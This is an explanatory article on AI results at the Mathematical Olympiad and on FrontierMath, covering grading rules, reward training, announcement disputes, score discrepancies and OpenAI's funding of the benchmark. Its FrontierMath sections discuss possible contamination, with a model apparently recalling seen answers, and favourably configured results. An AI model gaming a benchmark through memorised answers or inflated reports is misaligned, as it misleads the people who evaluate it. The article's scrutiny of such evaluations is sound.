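# Competing interpretations of AI results on the Mathematical Olympiad and FrontierMath

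## What the two tests measure and how models are trained for them

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest of six proof problems for pre-university students. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level on the IMO problems, and over the following year scores on FrontierMath rose steeply. People disagree about what we can infer from these results about AI's ability to do research, and so about AI timelines.

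A timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a comparable level of AI, will arrive. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as human experts, though some forecasters define it differently. A "short" timeline puts its arrival within a few years, and a "long" one puts it a decade or more away. Research matters to these forecasts because it is among the hardest intellectual work, and because AI that can do research may speed up AI development.

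There are three main readings of the results. The general-ability reading is that models' general reasoning is growing and other fields will follow. The special-case reading is that the results come from a domain where answers are unusually easy to check, and are weak evidence about performance on other work. The little-news reading is that the 2025 medal should have changed few forecasts, because earlier models were already near that level. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) made this argument a few weeks after the contest.

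### The Olympiad

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The IMO requires complete proofs, so a correct answer without an argument earns little, but partial progress can earn some points.

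In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025), a marker at both contests, explains that each problem gets a marking scheme before the exam, with points for typical kinds of progress. After the exam, the leaders of each national team assess their own students' scripts, and markers from the host country (the "coordinators") assess them independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to a chief coordinator and, if still unresolved, to the jury of team leaders.

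Medals depend on rank, so the cut-offs change every year. About half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The IMO's *Results* put the gold cut-off at 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In 2026 it was 29 again, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). This makes medal colours a poor measure of AI progress. Two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points on the 2024 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as the silver-medal standard. That score was one point below the gold cut-off for 2024 but four points above the one for 2021.

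To compare the problems themselves, people often use the MOHS rating (for Math Olympiad Hardness Scale). Its inventor is the same Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates problems in steps of 5. The scale formally runs to 60, but few problems go above 50. Some reference points:

- 5: the easiest problem that could still appear at the IMO;
- 25: medium, a comfortable fit for the second problem of a day;
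- 40: too hard for that slot, and even the strongest countries should drop points;
- 50: "brutal", with perhaps fewer than five students in the world solving it on the day.

Chen says the ratings are a personal opinion, and they can differ from the difficulty suggested by students' scores. Chen rated problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 contest equally, at 40, although students averaged 2.304 points on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. Chen argues that the marking scheme for problem 2 was too generous and that the problem used up the time students needed for problem 3. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) advised advanced students to stop using the scale, mostly because it had led to endless arguments influenced by ego.

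The scale is also difficult to apply to AI because it describes how hard a problem is for well-trained students. Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad has a rating of 5, yet Epoch AI reported that none of the publicly available models solved it in tests after the contest. The experimental models that did solve it used paragraphs of algebra where students use a single geometric observation.

### FrontierMath

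Each FrontierMath problem requires one exact answer rather than a proof, and a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may reason and run Python code, using up to one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number and sometimes a symbolic expression. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, however good its reasoning.

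Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems as samples and keeps the rest private so that models cannot just recall solutions from the internet, although OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to part of it. Models may search the web, whereas IMO contestants have only a pen and a ruler. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that search is allowed because the problems are not public and looking up papers is a normal part of the work.

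The benchmark has four tiers. Since a revision in June 2026, Tiers 1–3 have held 295 problems and Tier 4 has held 43. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. But an earlier breakdown in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* called Tier 3 roughly research level too. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

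The mathematician Yang-Hui He was one of thirty people who met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write Tier 4 of FrontierMath, as he recounts in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Their task was to invent problems that a professional might work on or give to a collaborator or a very gifted student. Each answer had to be exact and too long to guess. Yang-Hui He remembers a minimum of about 20 digits, which is stricter than the rule Epoch AI publishes. Requiring exact answers makes it practical to grade many problems. By contrast, First Proof, a project in which people check AI-written proofs, works in batches of ten problems because the checking takes so long.

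He reprints a public sample by the number theorist Ken Ono. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Take two functions, F and G, one built from an infinite sum and the other an infinite product.
2. Find the smallest prime number that meets four conditions from algebraic number theory. A second prime comes out of the same calculation.
3. The two primes fix a point on the number line. Work out the limit of a certain combination of F and G as their variable approaches that point.
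4. Find the simplest polynomial that has this limit as a root, put both primes into it, and combine the results by a given formula.

The answer is a single whole number of about seventy digits, so nobody gets it by luck, and according to He most mathematicians outside the field could not understand the question. But a correct answer doesn't show how the solver found it. A solver could compute the limit numerically to many decimal places, recognise the polynomial from the digits, and never prove that it was the right one. This would earn the full point on FrontierMath, while a similar shortcut at the IMO would lose most of the marks.

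### Answers, prose proofs and formal proofs

Checking a final answer takes a fraction of a second, provided that somebody has already worked out the right answer and stored it.

A natural-language proof, meaning one in ordinary mathematical prose, can't be checked against a stored answer, because many different proofs of the same statement can be correct. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that even very rigorous prose proofs leave out a lot of logical detail. The reader has to fill the gaps and decide whether a missing step is a harmless omission or a hole in the argument. Mathematicians have well-developed standards for this, but no simple program can apply them.

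A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, with enough detail for a computer to check every step. To prove in prose that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write the numbers as 2a and 2b and note that their sum is 2(a + b). In Lean, the author must also specify what "even" means, name a + b as the number whose double is the sum, and justify the equation from rules already in the system. Authors usually build such a proof interactively. They enter a command, and if it is valid, Lean applies it and lists what remains to be proved. They can also use definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain together.

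Two things still need a separate check. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a finished proof must contain none. The formal statement must also match the intended mathematics, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement proves the wrong thing. If both checks pass, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is correct, even if it runs to millions of lines.

Formal checking also works for open problems, because nobody needs to know the answer in advance. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, AI systems get 68 unsolved problems written in Lean and have to prove or disprove each within a fixed budget.

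### Training on verifiable rewards

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then usually train it on worked examples, and after that by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. For a long time the reward mostly came from human preferences, or from a second model trained to predict them. *AGPO* (2026) describes this kind of feedback as subjective and costly. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that in mathematics this reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.

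One round of training runs as follows:

1. The developer picks a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Each attempt gets a weight, which depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group.
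5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters, so that attempts with positive weights become more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely.

Then the process moves on to the next problem, over and over.

The weights need a formula. A widely used one belongs to a method with the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

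weight = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. A correct attempt is therefore 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The squares of these distances, 0.5625 and 0.0625, average 0.1875 over the eight attempts, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, about 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives a correct attempt a weight of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards the two successes and more gently away from each of the six failures. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model.

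The weights change a good deal with the number of correct attempts. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets about +2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets only about +0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So developers need many problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but a rare success still counts for more than a common one.

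This kind of training gives every token in an attempt the same weight. If the model makes a mistake halfway through but still reaches the right number, the update reinforces the mistake along with everything else. The training therefore rewards sound reasoning only insofar as it leads to right answers.

A FrontierMath-style question fits this procedure, and so does a theorem in Lean, where the reward depends on whether the proof passes the checker. The prose proofs of the IMO do not fit unless another model judges them. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement of OpenAI's 2025 result, in which the company's Alexander Wei said the result mattered partly because IMO submissions are long and hard to verify. If training can succeed without an automatic check, the special-case reading is much less convincing.

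### What research takes besides solving problems

In both tests, someone else has chosen the questions and knows they can be answered. Besides solving problems, research ability includes choosing which questions to work on, forming new concepts, judging which results are important, and explaining them so that other people can use them.

Critics cited this difference in July 2025. Marcus argued in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that contest skills are sometimes useful in original mathematics but far from the most important ones. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison posted on a blog, noted that contestants get an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles for AI. Epoch AI likewise does not regard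 the questions in its own benchmark as a direct representation of mathematical research.

Part of this criticism no longer holds. According to Yang-Hui He, AI had clearly shown by the autumn of 2026 that it could solve even open problems faster than people can. He leaves open whether it can come up with new problems, conjectures and fields. He and colleagues had earlier proposed a standard for this, the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI has to produce a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture has to be concrete enough to state and interesting enough that mathematicians take it up. As of He's account, no major conjecture had passed. The closest was a pattern in the statistics of elliptic curves, which number theorists are still working on, but people had guided the search that found it.

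Some of He's colleagues think AI will never be creative enough to open up new fields. He is more neutral because he thinks solving open problems already takes creativity and may lead to larger visions. Training a model to open up new fields is difficult at step 3 of the procedure above, because no stored answer or proof checker can determine whether a question was worth asking.

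## The Olympiad results of 2025 and 2026

### The silver-medal score of 2024

Google DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 and scored nothing on the other two. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Google DeepMind's account of its 2025 result, that experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and afterwards translated the proofs back. According to the company's earlier announcement, quoted by Willison (2025) in a blog post with the same title, the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Students have nine hours for the whole contest.

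When people translate the problems into formal language by hand, they have room to help the machine. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, raised this shortly before the 2025 contest in a forum thread started by Jiang (2025), *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*. A team can choose how to formalise a problem, and could privately try several versions until the machine makes progress on one. Buzzard was describing formal entries in general and did not accuse Google DeepMind of this.

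People in the same thread also disagreed about the one point that separated this score from gold. Ralph Furman thought the result amounted to gold, because any student who solved four problems would get at least one point on the other two. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator, replied that team leaders often ask for such points and coordinators are good at refusing them. The most obvious ideas may earn no points on the hardest problems.

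### Five problems out of six

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's contest. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode of its Gemini model. Both models got full marks on those five problems and no points on problem 6, so each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold cut-off.

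This time both models worked from the official problem statements, without any translation, and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI's model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours each without internet access or other tools, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with two of the three members of the team behind the model. Google DeepMind also reported keeping to the competition's time limit, and Willison notes that its model had no tools or internet access either.

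Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher than the models, including five with perfect scores. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports 67 gold medals, so 41 students must have tied with the models on 35. On Problem 6, six students got full marks, 55 got partial marks, and 569 got zero. Epoch AI rated the five problems that the models solved as easy to medium, and the sixth as far harder.

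OpenAI's model did not submit an answer to problem 6. Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that this was an early sign of progress, because models often give a confident wrong answer when they don't have a right one. Withholding wrong answers matters to mathematicians, who would have to read the output. Jason Rute remarked in Jiang's thread that a model writing prose proofs must either be right often enough to make them worth reading or filter out its own wrong answers. One unanswered problem is not much evidence that the model could filter out its wrong answers reliably.

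Other companies still used formal proofs in 2025. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five of the six problems and that ByteDance solved four. She adds that these systems needed specially written versions of the questions and still took days.

### Who marked the proofs

The IMO has no category for AI. In 2025 it invited several AI companies to a fringe event, where they presented their work to students. The companies also privately tested unreleased models on the problems. Google DeepMind had an arrangement with the IMO to get its solutions marked, but OpenAI did not.

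According to Luong and Lockhart, IMO coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students' scripts. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But he said on the closing day that the IMO could not validate the methods behind any AI result, including how much computing power was used, whether humans had been involved, and whether anyone could reproduce it.

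Even the phrase "officially graded" is disputed. Google DeepMind used it on 21 July. The next day, in *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who had helped to set and grade the problems called such claims "misrepresentations at best", without naming a company. The volunteer argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from using channels approved by everyone in charge of the problems and marking. It is unclear how many coordinators looked at Gemini's solutions, but Dolinar, the IMO's president, did endorse the score in a statement.

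Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. According to Wei's announcement, they worked independently and settled each score unanimously. Myers did not think any of the 91 coordinators at the contest had taken part. Three weeks earlier, Myers had written that the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's, using the same unpublished marking scheme. OpenAI's procedure did not meet this standard, but the company posted all five proofs online, so anyone with the necessary training can check them.

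The proofs are hard to check because they are written like terse notes to oneself, and some run to five or ten pages. Jiang skimmed a few and found them quite clear, but another participant in the thread could not follow them and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but a messy and unusual one takes much more work, including deciding how many points to deduct for each gap.

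OpenAI scored 35, the cut-off for gold, so losing one point would have meant a silver. Its gold is therefore less certain than Google DeepMind's. This hardly matters for forecasts of AI progress, because a model that scores 34 is about as capable as one that scores 35.

### The dispute over the announcement

OpenAI published its result at about 6 pm local time on the day of the closing ceremony. The volunteer grader puts this within an hour of the students receiving their medals. A comment on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* relayed a friend's claims that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait a week after the ceremony and that OpenAI had announced its result before the ceremony. OpenAI and the grader, who was critical of how the companies had behaved, both contradict the second claim.

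The first part has some support. Myers spoke that evening to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for Myers to pass on the general feeling among the jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the IMO's board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Google DeepMind waited only two days, but Hassabis said it had permission by then.

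OpenAI's Noam Brown gave a different account, which Willison quotes. Brown said that before publishing, OpenAI spoke to a member of the IMO's board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. It did, and nobody asked it to wait longer. To explain why OpenAI had no arrangement with the IMO, Brown said that the organisers had written about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and the IMO never approached it about a natural-language option. Myers had argued in June that developers who wanted independent marking should have approached the organisers themselves, well in advance.

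Both accounts can be true. The companies that worked with the IMO knew of a request to wait. OpenAI may have heard only a weaker version from one board member, though it could have asked more widely.

The early announcement led employees of another AI company to bring laptops to graders at the dinner after the ceremony and ask them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. The volunteer grader also complains that other companies then rushed out their own results and that the press wrote about AI instead of the students, though none of this affects whether the proofs are correct.

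### What the labs disclosed

The two labs described their methods in general terms and left out most of the numbers.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the "4.5-hour competition time limit" |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
| Computing power | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Parallel attempts | Undisclosed | Used "parallel thinking", number undisclosed |
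| Choice of final answer | Undisclosed | Explored and combined several possible solutions, details undisclosed |
| Mathematical material | Curated training data | Extra training data and a curated corpus of solutions |
| Hints | None mentioned | General hints and tips on IMO problems |

Some of these entries are ambiguous. Google DeepMind gave Gemini "access to" its corpus of solutions, which could mean that the model trained on them or could consult them during the exam. In a second thread started by Jiang (2025), *openai claiming gold medal results*, Junyan Xu quotes Brown as saying that OpenAI had trained on high-quality mathematical data and that the model looked nothing up during the test. Xu also read the two announcements as meaning that Gemini had used only one session of four and a half hours, while OpenAI's model had used two. Even if Xu is right, we can't tell from this which model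 used more computing power, because a model can run many lines of reasoning at once.

The hints could matter too. The coordinator asked whether the labs had published their exact prompts, since a small addition can make a problem much easier. The coordinator would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere. Google DeepMind described its hints as general, which suggests that they included nothing like this.

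It is also hard to say how specialised the models were. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods and not built a model for the IMO. Thang Luong told Axios that Google DeepMind's model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model", but the account he wrote with Lockhart lists additional training on theorem-proving data as well as the corpus and the hints.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, warned on Mastodon against treating AI capability as a single quantity. A tool's capability may vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance it gets and how its results are reported. He illustrated this with a team leader who changes the rules for six students. The leader might give them days for each problem, let them work together, steer them away from dead ends, or submit only the best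 of their six solutions. If none of the solutions is any good, the leader might quietly withdraw the team. Students who would not always reach bronze under the normal rules might then reliably reach gold. Tao did not aim this at any particular lab, and declined to comment on self-reported results unless the lab had disclosed its method before the contest.

Riehl applied the same reasoning to a common technique called "best-of-n", in which a model generates several solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. Students would probably score higher too if they could do this as a group. Myers's procedure, by contrast, allows an AI many attempts, as long as it decides for itself which ones the coordinators should look at. A solution would not count if the developers picked it as the best of a hundred attempts, because people would then be doing part of the work.

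These objections weaken any claim that the models beat most of the students on equal terms. They weaken less the claim that language models could now write correct proofs for five IMO problems, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to find it. The undisclosed cost matters more for forecasting, since an ability that is very expensive to use will spread slowly. Data Party THU's *AI’s Shift from Gold Medals to Cost‑Effective Quantitative Success* summarises a later post in which Tao asked for information on what a result cost and how often the method succeeds.

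The volunteer grader points out that the exam's content changes so much each year that it is close to impossible to compare models a year apart fairly. The rise from 28 to 35 points is therefore a poor measure of what changed between 2024 and 2025. It is more informative that translators and three-day computations were no longer used in 2025.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had got gold at the last IMO.

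The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai from 10 to 20 July, with 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants got full marks. Two Chinese companies then announced that their AI systems had too. Huawei's system was Celia, and dots-note-3.0 came from the social media company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote in English. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report on GMA News, says that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the rules prohibited any human intervention and that the companies sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

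RedNote's system is a language model. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that it is the lightest of three models in its family and was still in beta. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, which uses Celia's Chinese name, describes Huawei's system as an agent system built around the company's open-source model openPangu 2.0 Pro. That article lists "tool collaboration" among the system's advances, so it may not have worked under the no-tools condition that the labs reported in 2025. The agency's report gives no figures for computing power or the number of attempts.

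It does not list OpenAI or Google among the entrants either. It calls Huawei and RedNote the first labs to announce their scores and says that others might follow. The evidence on OpenAI's models in 2026 comes from people who ran them independently. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. Das wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. We have only Das's word for these scores, because the report does not say who graded the solutions. It also does not say how long the models took or what they cost.

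In a separate test, Cline, which makes a coding tool, had eight models attempt the 2026 problems with no tool except one for submitting a solution (*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each anonymized proof, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. The graders had a rubric and reference solutions. The median student scored 16.

| Model | Score out of 42 | Cost of the best run |
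|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

The scores are generous because Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, which is one of the format changes in Tao's example. The prices don't include the other runs. Three of the models cleared the gold cut-off of 29 by one point, so a single normal attempt or a stricter grader could easily have left them with a silver. Kimi K3, which got full marks in Das's run, dropped three points on problem 2 and four on problem 6 in Cline's. Cline says that retries, technical issues at the model's provider and small changes to the prompt can all shift a score, and the two tests also had different graders.

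The top of the table is better supported. Cline links to three other groups that also got a perfect score from GPT-5.6 Sol, though with different settings. A year earlier, a gold-level score had taken an unreleased model and an unknown amount of computing power, but by July 2026 anyone could get a higher score for a few dollars. Das concluded that the frontier of AI had moved "well past IMO math", and for the strongest models this seems right. It also means the contest can no longer show whether those models are improving.

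## FrontierMath scores, OpenAI's funding, and the errors found in 2026

FrontierMath started out much harder for AI than the Olympiad. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers, and in June 2026 Epoch AI disclosed errors in 42% of the problems. Both facts affect how much of the rise we can credit to better models.

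### The scores

An asterisk marks a score on the corrected problems of June 2026. Tier 4 dates from July 2025.

| Date | Who took the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Run or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | under 2% | – | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | 25.2% | – | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 32% | – | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 11% | – | Epoch AI |
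| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Average human team, on 23 selected problems | 19% | – | Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 25% | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52% | 35% | OpenAI |
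| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | – | 48% (23 of 48) | Google |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87%* | 88%* | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6%* | OpenAI |

The test itself changed several times over these two years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists most of the changes:

- The launch scores came from different code than the later ones.
- OpenAI tested o3 on a set of 180 problems. Epoch AI's later tests used 290.
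- In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, because more and more of them were running out. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models.
- Technical failures can count as wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems this way, so its 19% could have been as high as 25%.

Small differences on Tier 4 mean little, because one problem is worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in October 2025 by solving six problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time and eight different problems in total.

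In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. A second run added 5.4 points to the share of problems solved at least once, and each further doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. After 32 runs, the share was still below 50%. Across all the models Epoch AI had tested, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once.

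### Two scores for o3

OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 was about 15 percentage points higher than Epoch AI's. *Nobody’s Perfect* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen, who said on the livestream that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means using a lot of computing power on each problem. Epoch AI tested the released model itself and got about 10%, a result it published on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's.

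Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) or more computing power, or the difference in problem sets may have affected the scores. The problem sets can't fully explain the gap, because 25.2% of 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. If the later set still contained all of the original 180, the released o3 solved at most 29 of them. So the rest of the gap must come from how OpenAI ran the model, or from differences between the model it tested and the one it released. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that Epoch AI attributed the gap to a version of o3 with more computing power than the public one.

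OpenAI also reported a higher score than Epoch AI for o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 forum post, compares OpenAI's 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. In OpenAI's test, the model did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the whole test. In Epoch AI's runs, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI's even scores are weak evidence that the model had seen the answers, since it could recall a memorized answer to a hard problem as easily as one to an easy problem. The evidence is weak because the two tests used different settings and problems.

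Neither of OpenAI's early scores measures what a customer could get from the model at the time. Epoch AI's scores are a better measure because Epoch tested the public versions and published its settings.

### How the models got their answers

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* collects reactions to GPT-5.2 from several mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems. Ken Ono, a number theorist, was mostly positive about the solution to one of his problems but found its explanation lacking in rigour. Dan Romik, also a number theorist, was impressed. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, said the models' solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

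GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. The rules allow such shortcuts, but a problem solved this way tests reasoning less than its author intended.

There are also signs of ability beyond recall. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, then solved a different and harder version that Hass suggested. A model that had only memorised the original answer would not have solved the second version.

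One author thought models kept getting his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When the question came up in his own research, he had to try to prove it, and he learned that the truth was more subtle.

### How well people do

No mathematician knows all the fields that FrontierMath covers, so it is hard to say what a good human score would be. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to estimate one. About forty specialists and very strong undergraduates competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or suited the specialists present.

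The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together, they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to medium effort, solved 22%, or five problems, all of which at least one team had also solved. The model and the average team did about equally well, since a three-point difference means little with so few problems.

The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark. Epoch AI adjusted for this and got 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams combined, so it put the human baseline at roughly 30–50%. It also noted that the adjustment may be wrong, because the same calculation gives o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, where the model actually scored 19%. If the method inflates the human scores by the same factor, the range drops to about 15–27%.

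The teams, however, had only an afternoon for 23 problems. The baseline is therefore an estimate of what a mixed team can do in a few hours, and specialists with a month would probably do far better. Models had reached the top of Epoch AI's range by early 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. Claude Fable 5's score of 87% is well above that range, although no human team has tried the corrected problems.

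### How the funding came out

Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of the benchmark. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the launch in November 2024 but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December.

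Dozens of mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim that most of them believed their work would stay private and only Epoch AI would use it. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, but it did not do this systematically or name the lab.

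The contract only partly excuses Epoch AI's incomplete disclosure to contributors. It barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it could have told every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

On 20 December, a few hours before the o3 livestream, Epoch AI posted a new version of the FrontierMath paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Readers therefore saw o3's score without knowing that OpenAI had the solutions.

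The issue became widely known in January 2025 through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Its author complained about the secrecy and had heard second-hand that OpenAI had access to the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that this was largely true. He apologised to the contributors and said Epoch AI should have made transparency towards them a condition of the deal. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material.

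Contributors and other forum users complained that some mathematicians might have refused to work for OpenAI, or asked for more money than they would from a non-profit, had they known about its funding. They also said that others may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, when they were also giving an AI developer a useful tool for improving its models. One commenter objected only to the concealment, not to the funding or the access.

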